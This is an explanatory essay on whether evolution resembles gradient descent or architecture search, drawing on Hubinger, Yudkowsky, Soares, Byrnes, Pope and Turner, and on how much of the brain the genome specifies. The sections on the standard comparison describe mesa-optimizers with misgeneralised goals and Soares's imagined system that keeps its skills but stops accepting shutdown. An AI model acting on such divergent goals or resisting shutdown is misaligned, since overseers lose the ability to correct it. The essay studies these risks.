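# Should evolution be compared with architecture and hyperparameter search rather than with gradient descent?

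## What is being compared when AI training is likened to evolution?

Writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often liken the training of a neural network to biological evolution. Both processes make many small changes that tend to raise a score, and both can produce something intricate that nobody designed piece by piece. In human evolution, the score was reproduction. Ancestors who left more descendants passed on more of their genes, but this process produced a species whose members want friendship and good food and who invented contraception. These writers worry that developers will likewise train an AI system to be helpful and get one that pursues something else.

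Some accept that story about humans but dispute which part of AI development it resembles. On their view, evolution roughly corresponds to engineers choosing a network's design and settings, and training corresponds to experience changing one brain over a lifetime. The two views support different conclusions from the human case, and distinguishing them requires some terms from machine learning and biology.

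### How a network learns

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, by Steven Byrnes, introduces the subject with a program that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle more or less any intellectual task.) The program uses a neural network to turn the pixels on the screen into moves. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and the program runs into ghosts. Training changes the weights, and whatever the finished program has learned about ghosts and corridors is stored in them.

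Improving the weights requires a loss, a single number that measures how badly the program is doing. For a game, the programmers usually start with a reward function, a rule that assigns points to events, such as ten for eating a dot and minus five hundred for dying. They then define the loss so that lowering it makes high-scoring moves more likely.

Gradient descent is the procedure that does the lowering. (The usual abbreviation is SGD, for stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a random sample of the data.) For every weight, the procedure estimates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger, and then moves the weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

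new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If the slope for some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. The same step adjusts all the other weights in the same way, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. The procedure then repeats with a fresh sample.

Training does not change the network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has and what connects to what. It also does not change the reward function or the other hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which programmers set beforehand. People often make these choices by experience and guesswork, but they can also use a second program to make them. In an architecture search, that program might propose fifty designs, train a new Pac-Man player from scratch with each, compare the players' scores, and base the next fifty designs on the best ones.

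Architecture and hyperparameter search involves two searches, one nested in the other. The outer loop sets up a learner, the inner loop trains it, and the outer loop then scores the result and revises the set-up. In the plain version, the outer loop never adjusts individual weights, and it discards each trained learner after scoring it, so only the set-up carries over to the next round.

### How natural selection works

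*The Nature of Natural Selection* (Futuyma, 2004) describes natural selection as "nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate". It has no programmer and no written objective. Futuyma's example is the gut bacterium *E. coli* in surroundings rich in lactose. If a mutation makes the enzyme that digests lactose more active, bacteria with the mutation feed better and divide faster than their neighbours, so after enough generations most of the population carries it. Natural selection requires only that a gene become more frequent because of what it does for its carriers.

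Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in his essay *An Alien God* that there are as many evolutions as there are breeding populations, which talk of "evolution" as a single designer obscures. Genes that make foxes good at catching rabbits spread among foxes, while genes that make rabbits good at escaping spread among rabbits, and no overall plan reconciles the two.

Selection tends to increase what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in getting copies of its genes into later generations through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Relatives count because they share genes. A niece carries on average half as many of a person's genes as a daughter does, so helping to raise two nieces can spread those genes as much as raising one daughter. People who speak of evolution's "objective" or "loss function" mean inclusive genetic fitness.

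### The standard comparison

In the standard comparison, natural selection corresponds to gradient descent and the human mind to the trained network. The comparison starts from a puzzle that Yudkowsky posed in another early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. If selection favoured only the copying of genes, why are people not consciously obsessed with copying their genes? Creatures with that obsession would have sex only to reproduce and would see no point in sex with birth control.

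The most careful version of the comparison is in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. Most trained networks are more like the bottle cap, but a network could learn to plan. There would then be two optimizers: gradient descent, which the paper calls the base optimizer, and the network, which it calls the mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below").

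If a trained network is itself an optimizer, its objective can differ from the one gradient descent uses. Programmers write gradient descent's objective, but the network's own is whatever objective happened to yield good performance during training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so training does not favour either goal. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may then walk competently to a red object instead of the door. This is called misgeneralisation, in which a system in new conditions pursues something other than what training was meant to instil.

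The paper uses evolution to illustrate the same gap. On its account, plants only carry out routines that selection has built in, but human brains make plans, and the objectives that guide those plans do not include the frequency of one's genes in the population. People can therefore decide not to have children. A footnote calls the comparison "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but warns that it will not survive close scrutiny. An existence proof shows that a search for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but not how often that happens.

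Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, take the analogy further and draw two predictions from human evolution.

The first claim is that trained systems will have goals other than their training objective. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that even hard training on an exact loss function does not make a system represent that loss internally and keep pursuing it when conditions change. He writes that this is what happened "in the only case we know about", human evolution, and he believes there are theoretical reasons to expect it again: the first workable solutions that a limited search finds will not be ones that aim at the search's own criterion. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, proposes a mechanism. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They could not reason abstractly enough to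 do either for the sake of genetic fitness. By the time their descendants could, they were already motivated by hunger and pleasure, and they used their new intelligence to serve those motives, for example by inventing condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

In the post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares distinguishes a modest claim from a bolder one. The modest claim, which is hard to deny, is that humans do not literally maximise genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The bolder claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Moving from the first claim to the second requires a reason to think AI training will leave as wide a gap as evolution did between what the process selects for and what the resulting agents value. The human case provides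 such a reason only if evolution and AI training are alike in the relevant respects.

The second prediction, that capabilities will generalise further than good behaviour, does not follow from the first. A system whose skills and goals both failed in new conditions would be useless rather than dangerous, so the argument depends on an asymmetry between the two. Yudkowsky argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to false predictions, which raise the loss, whereas a slightly wrong goal does not raise the loss as long as it leads to the right behaviour on the training examples. Soares describes the same asymmetry as a well into which many kinds of training push a system: all of them teach roughly the same lessons about how to think accurately, while what the system uses its thinking for remains a free parameter.

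Human abilities seem to have carried over to new environments much better than the tie between human behaviour and reproductive success did. People reached the Moon with brains that selection had shaped for a very different life, without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

Soares calls the corresponding moment in AI development the "sharp left turn". He imagines a company that trains its systems in video games and simulations, and finds that they follow instructions, accept being shut down and answer moral questions correctly. Then one system's abilities become general. It keeps the skills it acquired in training but no longer accepts being shut down, and the company discovers that it had learned very little from its early success. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in human history. Behaviour stayed tied to fitness even after farming began, some 40,000 years into what he counts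 as a 50,000-year rise, and separated from it only late, during a burst of technology that included contraception. The argument also concerns speed. Quintin Pope's critique, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, summarises it as the claim that training will create some inner process which gains capabilities much faster than gradient descent can add them, as human civilisation advanced faster than genetic change.

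Soares admits that he expects little further evidence to arrive before the turn itself, so people who doubt this view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late. Good behaviour in present systems is weak evidence against the view, because the prediction is that systems will behave well at first and fail later. That leaves the theoretical argument about asymmetry and the one historical example, evolution, which is therefore unusually important to the case.

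### The comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". In one of its stories, as a student retells it on a Bucknell University course site, an alien who knows how early humans lived tries to guess what they will eventually like to eat and doesn't think of ice cream. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, similarly paraphrases the book's core claim as being that knowing selection or training produced a mind does little to help predict what it will want outside the conditions in which it was produced.

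In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that many people do want children. They argue that people care about children, family and love, which used to go together with genetic fitness, but that most people do not care in any deep sense about fitness itself.

The supplement also acknowledges more of the difference between the two processes than the slogan does. According to its page *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, natural selection and gradient descent both blindly adjust inner parameters to get a required outward behaviour, but the parameters are of very different kinds. Selection had to fit everything into a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and a whole brain has to grow from that.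 Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the AI directly, and can store far more information from a thousand batches of text than selection adds to genes over a thousand generations.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference makes matters worse. They argue that because the genome had so little room, the simplest way to produce an ancestor who looked like a good friend was to produce one who was a good friend. Gradient descent can fit an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so that shortcut is less necessary. This reasoning may be sound, but it changes what the human case is evidence for. If the size of the genome helped determine which motives humans ended up with, the details of the process matter, and the fact that both processes "optimise" something is not enough to predict the results of one from the results of the other.

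### At which level did evolution work?

A footnote on the same page comes close to the rival view. According to the footnote, natural selection tries out alternative ways for genes to construct an organism, whereas gradient descent fills in the parameters of a fixed skeleton. In the Pac-Man example, the architecture search tried out alternative constructions.

An AI project has three levels: the choice of a set-up, the training that follows, and the finished network at work. Animals that learn also have three. Selection changes the genome over generations, experience changes the brain over a lifetime, and the brain at any given moment perceives, plans and acts. Which level counts as "outer" depends on the comparison. Yudkowsky calls gradient descent "outer" in contrast to the thinking of the trained network, but in an architecture search gradient descent is the inner loop. The standard comparison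 pairs natural selection with training, the middle level on the machine's side. A question posted on the forum LessWrong, *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, asks whether that is one level too low, since selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting state and the rules by which experience alters it. Hubinger and colleagues call a higher-level process that produces or tunes a base optimizer a "meta-optimizer", though they treat evolution as the base optimizer.

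The outer-loop comparison pairs natural selection with architecture and hyperparameter search, and gradient descent with lifetime learning. Which pairing is right depends on the level of a learning system at which evolution worked, which is a question about brains as much as about machines.

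## What is the case for comparing evolution with architecture and hyperparameter search?

Byrnes set out the outer-loop comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. He compared the human genome to the code that programmers write to train and run the program, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and how an adult thinks and acts to how the trained program plays.

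The genome is like the code of a learning program in that it contains little of the knowledge the learner ends up with. The code for a program that learns to play Pac-Man contains nothing about how to slip past two ghosts in a corridor, which the program learns in training. Byrnes thinks the genome similarly supplies ways of learning and a set of innate likes and dislikes, while experience supplies nearly all the knowledge. Many evolutionary psychologists disagree, as he acknowledges in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, so the comparison depends partly on the evidence about innate wiring.

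The likes and dislikes matter here as much as the learning rules. Byrnes treats them as the brain's reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He expects that programmers who build a brain-like AI will have a "reward function slot" in their source code and can put whatever they want in it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many specific cost functions (another name for losses), which might train different parts of the cerebral cortex in what the animal needs to learn. On either account, evolution set the objectives of the learning as well as how it works.

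### Which level does each process change?

In 2023 Pope sorted the parts of any learning system, animal or artificial, into three levels.

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Configures the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connectome (the pattern of connections between neurons) | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies stored learning to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations (the numbers passing through the network) |

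When a ghost appears on the screen, the network's activations change at once, and the next frame overwrites them. Likewise, a person's neurons fire as she reads a sentence. If she remembers it, some of the connections between those neurons change, but her genome does not.

The objection to the standard comparison is that natural selection changes the top level, whereas gradient descent, like lifetime learning, changes the middle one. Selection affects what an animal learns only through the genome.

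The comparison is weakest once training has ended. A trained Pac-Man program plays with fixed weights, whereas people never stop learning, so a model that answers questions with fixed weights has no exact human counterpart. Byrnes says a person whose brain had stopped updating itself would be like an amnesiac, unable even to carry on a conversation. He thinks a general AI may well keep learning as people do, which would make the match closer.

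### The comparison as two nested searches

Some notation makes the pairings easier to check. Let g be a genome and E an environment. Let w*(g, E) stand for what a learner built by g has learned in E, and let F be the expected fitness of an animal that has learned it. Evolution then looks like this:

outer loop: choose g to maximise F(w*(g, E))

inner loop: learn w*(g, E) by living in E with the brain that g builds

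Hyperparameter search has the same form. Let h be a set-up, let D be the training data or the simulated game, and let V be the trained system's score on a test:

outer loop: choose h to maximise V(w*(h, D))

inner loop: learn w*(h, D) by running gradient descent on D with the set-up h

| Evolution | Hyperparameter search | Role |
|---|---|---|
| g, the genome | h, the set-up | What the outer loop varies |
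| E, the environment | D, the data or game | What the learner learns from |
| w*(g, E), the brain's connections after learning | w*(h, D), the weights after training | What the inner loop produces |
| F, expected fitness | V, the test score | What the outer loop compares |

Suppose a species of bird lives in two valleys, the first with berry bushes at its eastern end and the second with bushes at its western end. A gene that makes sugar rewarding spreads in both valleys because the birds that carry it learn to fly to the bushes. Although g is the same in both, the learned w* is "fly east" in the first valley and "fly west" in the second. Selection affects these habits only indirectly, through the gene.

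The difference from gradient descent shows up in the slopes. For a small change in the genome,

effect on fitness = (effect of the genome on what the animal learns) × (effect of that learning on fitness)

Gradient descent skips the first factor because it changes the weights directly, whereas evolution can only alter the conditions of learning and so affects what is learned indirectly.

The notation makes evolution look more like architecture and hyperparameter search than it is, in two ways. First, nobody chooses g, and selection need not find a maximum. Second, the genome also affects fitness without any learning, for example through thick fur or a gut enzyme, so a fuller formula would be F(w*(g, E), g, E). Traits like fur don't weaken the comparison, but if the genome also wires much of an animal's behaviour directly, selection produces some of the behaviour that the comparison attributes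 to lifetime learning.

### Three claims that need separate support

People who make this case usually argue that evolution acts on the learning set-up, that it passes on almost nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, and that evidence about AI training should therefore come from lifetime learning.

The claim that evolution acts on the set-up, expressed in the formula above, is about where selection makes its changes. It does not imply that each generation starts from scratch. For example, engineers could search over set-ups by revising a learning algorithm many times, while carrying the accumulated knowledge from one version to the next. Byrnes considers this possibility for AI.

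In most animals, though, the learning does disappear. Pope describes a cycle in which a generation is born, its members together take many billions of learning steps, they die and all of that learning is lost, and differences in reproductive success slightly change the mix of genes. Human culture is a partial exception, since parents and teachers pass on some of what they know. But this knowledge reaches the next generation through its surroundings, E in the formula, and each child still has to learn it.

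Neither of these claims is enough to establish where to look for evidence about AI, as the immune system shows. Selection shaped the genes that build the immune system, which learns during an animal's life which microbes to attack, largely by multiplying whichever cells happen to carry a receptor that fits. That learning dies with the animal, apart from some antibodies that a mother passes to her young. So evolution acts on the set-up of immune learning and passes on almost none of its results, just as with the brain, but nobody would study immune memory to predict which goals a language model will acquire.

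The argument also requires that whatever in lifetime learning produces the human trait in question be present in AI training and play a similar part there. Without this premise, the argument shows at most that evolution is the wrong place to look, and lifetime learning might be the wrong place too.

### Which causes do brains and AI training share?

Pope states a version of this premise in the discussion of *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a reply to him by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He argues that how closely two processes resemble each other does not settle what can be inferred about one from the other. He builds a causal model of each process and uses the known outcome of one to revise his estimates of its causes. He then carries over only the revisions to causes that also appear in the other model, and works out what they imply there.

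A cause shared by evolution and AI training may imply nothing interesting about either, as with the laws of physics, which both obey. A shared cause may also have different effects in each. More optimisation, from a better optimiser or a longer run, produces more progress in both. In AI development, this suggests that the steady improvement developers already see with scale will continue. In evolution, Pope argues, it should lead to a sudden leap once culture allows the results of fast learning within lifetimes to accumulate.

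His reason for setting the evolutionary case aside is clearest in the odds form of Bayes's rule. Let X be a general cause that would produce sharp left turns in many kinds of optimisation process.

new odds of X = old odds of X × P(human sharp left turn, given X) / P(human sharp left turn, given no X)

Pope reads Soares as giving the leap in human history a probability near one if X is true and near zero if X is false, which would make it very strong evidence for X. Pope thinks the probability is near one even if X is false, because evolution's two-level structure would still have produced the leap. The ratio of the two probabilities is then about one, so the leap hardly changes the odds of X.

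Mowshowitz replies that if civilisation had grown slowly over millions of years, among people who consciously pursued genetic fitness, it would seem crazy not to become more optimistic about AI. He concludes that what actually happened must count the other way. The logic is right, but it leaves open how much the actual outcome counts. Suppose someone gives a pessimistic claim about AI a 30 per cent chance, thinks the actual human outcome was 99 per cent likely, and would have lowered that 30 per cent to 5 per cent if the other outcome had occurred. Seeing the actual outcome then raises the claim's probability only to about 30.3 per cent. Pope calls Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible, and if he is right, both men's points can stand. Their real disagreement is about how inevitable the human outcome was, given the way evolution works.

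Pope thinks brains pass the test that evolution fails, and he gives two examples. Brains reduce their prediction errors with a local rule that is not gradient descent, so other rules can compete with gradient descent, at least on brain-like architectures. Brains also learn from far less data than GPT-4 did, so architectures that need far less data must exist. Both inferences seem reasonable, but they show only that efficient learning is possible, and neither concerns how a system comes to value anything. The first even depends on the brain's learning rule being different from the one AI developers use. The second assumes that brains need less data because of how they learn rather than because of knowledge already in the genome.

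For values, Pope relies on a broader similarity between the human brain and leading AI systems. He describes both as models of the world that learn mostly by predicting their inputs, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) to steer them. AI researchers arrived at this design by looking for whatever worked on language, not by copying the brain, and Pope takes the convergence as a sign that few kinds of learning process can produce powerful minds. He is a leading researcher in shard theory, which Filan (2023) describes as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on what AI training and human lifetime learning have in common. Shard theory depends on the premise about shared causes being true of values in particular.

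Byrnes accepts the comparison between the genome and code, but he rejects much of the likeness between lifetime learning and the training of language models. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* he argues that language models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating the text they observe. He thinks this differs profoundly from anything in biology, including the way people imitate one another, because a person copies someone when she has a reason to want to. He sees lifetime learning as a guide to a different kind of AI, one that plans and learns from reward as he believes the brain does. So people who agree about what evolution corresponds to in machine learning can still disagree about whether human lifetime learning is informative about language models.

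Pope also limits his claim for lifetime learning in a footnote to his essay on the sharp left turn. He thinks it is much more informative about AI than evolution is, but he considers that a very low bar and does not think lifetime learning is especially informative.

### Who takes evolution's place?

Byrnes expects engineers, chiefly, to carry out the search over set-ups. He argues mainly against the idea that an automated search will do most of the design work on a general AI and leave programmers puzzled by the result. In his view, automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are very complicated, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles. If each trial of a learner takes weeks or months, the outer loop receives so little information that it could hardly invent a new way of learning,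 though it can still tune a learning rate.

A commenter objected that Co-Reyes and colleagues had already used an evolutionary search in 2021 to find reinforcement-learning algorithms, and that it had rediscovered a standard one, temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that the search had filled in one formula inside what were probably thousands of lines of human code, and that the researchers could write down and explain that formula. They had also made sure beforehand that existing algorithms were among the options. He grants that tuning a general AI's settings automatically would parallel evolution, and that developers will probably do it.

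Another commenter thought Byrnes had underrated how much design gradient descent does. Engineers don't tell a network to use its early layers for vision and some later part for language. That layout emerges in training. On this view, gradient descent does part of the job that evolution did when it laid out the brain's regions. Byrnes guessed that the brain's regional layout takes hundreds or low thousands of bits to specify, not millions, and that engineers could supply them through architecture search, hints from anatomy, or trial and error. The disagreement is about how much of an AI's structure comes from its code and how much from its training, which can't be settled by a table with three levels.

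Pope thinks the analogy also fails when engineers are put in evolution's place, because programmers choose an optimiser for reasons nothing like those that led evolution to "pick" one. He illustrates this with a fictional carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the firm use armed landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers, Pope says, can learn almost nothing from it. Mowshowitz answered that discovering such a firm would be valuable because it would show how far corporations can be trusted to notice obvious dangers. But evolution is not a corporation that overlooked a danger, so its record is no evidence about how organisations fail.

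In Pope's view, AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, whereas evolution is an outer search over learners that each start from scratch, learn for billions of steps and vanish after a single outer step. If so, natural selection may resemble architecture search quite closely and still be a poor guide to AI development, because architecture search plays a small part in it.

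*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a version of the human story that Byrnes has since found useful, in which he imagines an intelligent designer called "Ev" who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years. Pope's objection about motives has less force against this version, because its lesson depends on how closely AI developers will watch their systems and whether they will step in when the learning goes wrong, rather than on why Ev chose those conditions. Evolution could not step in within a lifetime.

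## How much of an adult brain does the genome specify?

A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt without any practice. Pope describes each animal's learning as starting from scratch, but a newborn brain should then resemble a neural network with random weights, which does nothing useful until it is trained. How much such skills weaken the outer-loop comparison depends on how much of the brain the genome wires directly.

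### Counting the information

The human genome has 3.1 billion base pairs. At two bits each, it holds at most 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes. The amount available for the brain must be smaller, because the same DNA also has to build the heart and the liver. *Lost in translation*, a neuroscience paper with a similar calculation, treats it as implausible that every position in the genome has a function and matters to the brain. If a tenth of the genome contributed to the brain's wiring, that would be under 80 megabytes.

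Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, estimates how much a complete list of the brain's connections would require. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least a thousand synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. For each synapse, the list has to pick out one target among 10¹¹ neurons, which takes about 37 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10¹¹):

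10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* cites a more conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ bits, assuming one bit per synapse, which is still about 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

An animal with a small brain can have a genome large enough to specify every connection. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has about 91,000 entries. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) put the capacity of the worm's genome at about 200 million bits, more than enough to store the whole table.

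The human genome therefore cannot list every synapse, but it can contain rules that generate connections, and a short rule can wire any number of neurons. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. A rule that links cells carrying one surface molecule to cells carrying another produces a more elaborate pattern. Zador also gives the more extreme example of an instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the game's rules. The instruction is very short, but the resulting network can be enormous because a search fills in the details.

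The genome's bit count limits how many different brains genomes could specify, not how capable a brain can be at birth. Codes of 6.2 billion bits can specify only a tiny fraction of all possible wiring patterns, but that fraction might include some very good ones. Some of what the genome leaves unspecified comes from chance rather than learning. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the fine wiring of the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning.

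Specifying rewards probably takes much less of the genome than specifying knowledge would. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes or desires would take millions or billions. By these rough estimates, a genome of this size could easily hold the first description, but not the second as an explicit list.

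### The case that most of the brain starts out ignorant

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume and consists mainly of the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum (a deeper region that helps select actions) and the cerebellum (a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement). He hypothesizes that this subsystem at first produces signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only as it learns. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and contains innate drives and reflexes.

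Learning from scratch does not mean that the mind starts as a blank slate, because Byrnes thinks the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan and the hyperparameters, some of which change as the animal grows. Fifty thousand different learning algorithms in fifty thousand patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts there are so many. The learning also need not be about the outside world. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't specify how to sing one. The bird learns how by trial and error, and people would still rightly call the song innate.

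Some of Byrnes's evidence is that different areas of the cortex handle vision, language, movement and planning with broadly similar circuitry. They could all be running one learning algorithm on different inputs, much as engineers can train the same kind of network to produce text, images or music. A commenter on his post objected that cortical areas differ in thickness and in how they develop. Byrnes regards these differences as variations in hyperparameters and architecture.

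He also points to the cerebellum's granule cells, which number about 50 billion in an adult and combine incoming signals in many ways before passing them on. He finds it hard to believe that a genome of under a gigabyte could specify each cell's exact inputs. If the combinations are random at a small scale, the cells that receive them can do nothing useful until learning has picked out the informative ones. He isn't sure that the wiring is random in vertebrates, since the direct evidence comes from flies.

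Maps of the cell types in the mouse brain provide newer support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain vast numbers of neurons but relatively few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have far more types for their size. The paper's explanation is that a learning system grows by copying the same modules, whereas each innate reflex or drive needs its own machinery. Swallowing, for instance, requires a circuit that moves dozens of muscles in the right order while monitoring the animal's breathing.

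The cell counts come from several independent atlases, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation of them is not independent of Byrnes, whom they credit with inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. We also can't infer from the number of cell types how a newborn's cortical cells are connected, so an area with only a few types could still start with useful wiring.

People who grow up without one of the senses provide a more direct test of whether experience determines what an area of cortex does. Turner (2022) points out in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that the cortex develops very different functional areas in people blind from birth. Sensory-substitution devices rely on a similar flexibility, since their users learn to recognise shapes from a camera's picture that has been turned into touch or sound. Experience seems to affect even basic perception. A commenter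 on Turner's post cites a 1960s survey of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

All this shows that experience can change what the cortex does, but not that the cortex starts out useless. The best-supported objection to Byrnes cites experiments in which researchers kept animals' eyelids shut from before they could see, then recorded from the visual cortex. Many cells already responded to lines at particular angles, and inputs from the two eyes were already arranged in an orderly map. The commenter who raised this objection adds that we should expect evolution to have given the cortex a head start on edges, because edges have been around for as long as eyes have.

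Byrnes allows for some learning before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before an animal can see, and he suggests that they may be artificial training data. This could save the hypothesis, but would make it less useful for separating the effects of evolution from those of learning. If the genome produces both the learner and the data it first learns from, evolution has largely determined the result, even though the cortex technically learned it.

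Byrnes says he is confident mainly because he has assumed the hypothesis for years and found satisfying explanations for many facts about the brain. Other people will find that hard to evaluate. He thinks evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree, and that most neuroscientists have never asked the question in these terms.

### Can the genome point at a learned concept?

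Turner's argument is about which motives the genome could install. He begins with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. During training the AI will probably form some concept of a tree, but nobody can predict which weights will hold that concept or in what form. So the engineer can't write code in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are.

According to Turner, the genome is in the same position. A child learns the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form in the same neurons in everyone. An innate circuit that made people afraid whenever they thought about death would have to connect to those neurons, but the genome has no fixed address for them. Turner concludes that the genome cannot directly tie fear to the thought of death, or guilt to the thought of cheating on a partner. For the same reason, it couldn't attach desire to the idea of having many descendants,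 as Byrnes also notes.

The genome can use signals that arrive at predictable places. Turner accepts that the genome could connect a simple detector of cute faces to cells in the retina and make it trigger a reward. Learning could then build a lasting concern for children from that reward. The argument therefore allows a lot of innate influence on values, as long as the influence starts from something like a sight, a smell or a bodily state.

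The argument also requires only that the particular concept form in an unpredictable place, not that the whole cortex learn from scratch. One possible objection is that concepts end up in reliable positions relative to one another, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further on. Turner replies that blind people's concept of a person must form in a very different position, yet they care about others. A circuit wired to the concept's usual position therefore couldn't explain why people care.

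One commenter suggested that evolution gets around this obstacle by using an innate stand-in that coincides with the right concept early in life. A newly hatched chick has a crude circuit that responds to large moving things nearby, which are nearly always its parents. While that circuit is active, the chick learns what its parents look like, and it then relies on this learned recognition instead. Chicks can also imprint on a human or even a glider, which fits this account. Turner answered that imprinting starts from something the chick can see, so it does not show that the genome can find an abstract concept.

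Another commenter argued that bodies had complicated control systems for hunger, danger and reproduction long before mammals had a large cortex. In this account, the cortex learns partly by predicting those systems' signals, so its concepts become connected to them as they form. Just imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the body's old fear responses. Turner agreed that his post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the mechanism also applies to abstract concepts.

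Turner first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had built a circuit to detect thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3. Those numbers seem too low, given how little anyone knows about the route through bodily signals. It is much safer to conclude that if the genome does reach abstract ideas, it does so indirectly, through signals it can locate.

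### Animals that are competent at birth

Zador's first argument for innateness is that some abilities appear early. A squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, which he argues is too soon for even a very clever learning algorithm to have worked everything out. Innate behaviour can also be elaborate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives another example of innate behaviour, that of turtles heading for the sea after hatching.

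Zador compares two competing species to explain why selection would favour this. One performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If they're otherwise equal, more of the first species survive that month, and its generations are shorter. The advantage shrinks when conditions change within a lifetime or differ from place to place, as with the berry bushes in the two valleys.

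Byrnes can accept nearly all these examples, because he puts innate behaviour in the steering subsystem. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to one that makes them run. He criticises Zador's paper for treating the brain as a single unit without considering whether the brainstem and cortex differ. He's right that we can learn little about the cortex from a mouse fleeing a shadow. But the location matters less for comparing evolution with AI training, because a complete circuit for fleeing is a product of selection wherever it is in the brain, and the behaviour requires no lifetime learning.

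Faces are a harder case. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces when they first saw them. Zador infers that innate circuitry provides a scaffold for recognizing faces, and that experience then adds the faces of particular people. Alternatively, a crude detector in the brainstem could make newborns look at faces, which would give the cortex examples to learn from. The genome has a role in both accounts, but they differ on whether the cortex itself starts with a template.

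Recent brain research hasn't settled this question. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports such categories at two months of age, in a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which visual categories form slowly, but two months is also enough time for a lot of learning. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds of experience, which implies more than 2.5 million by two months. In support of his own view, he cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond.

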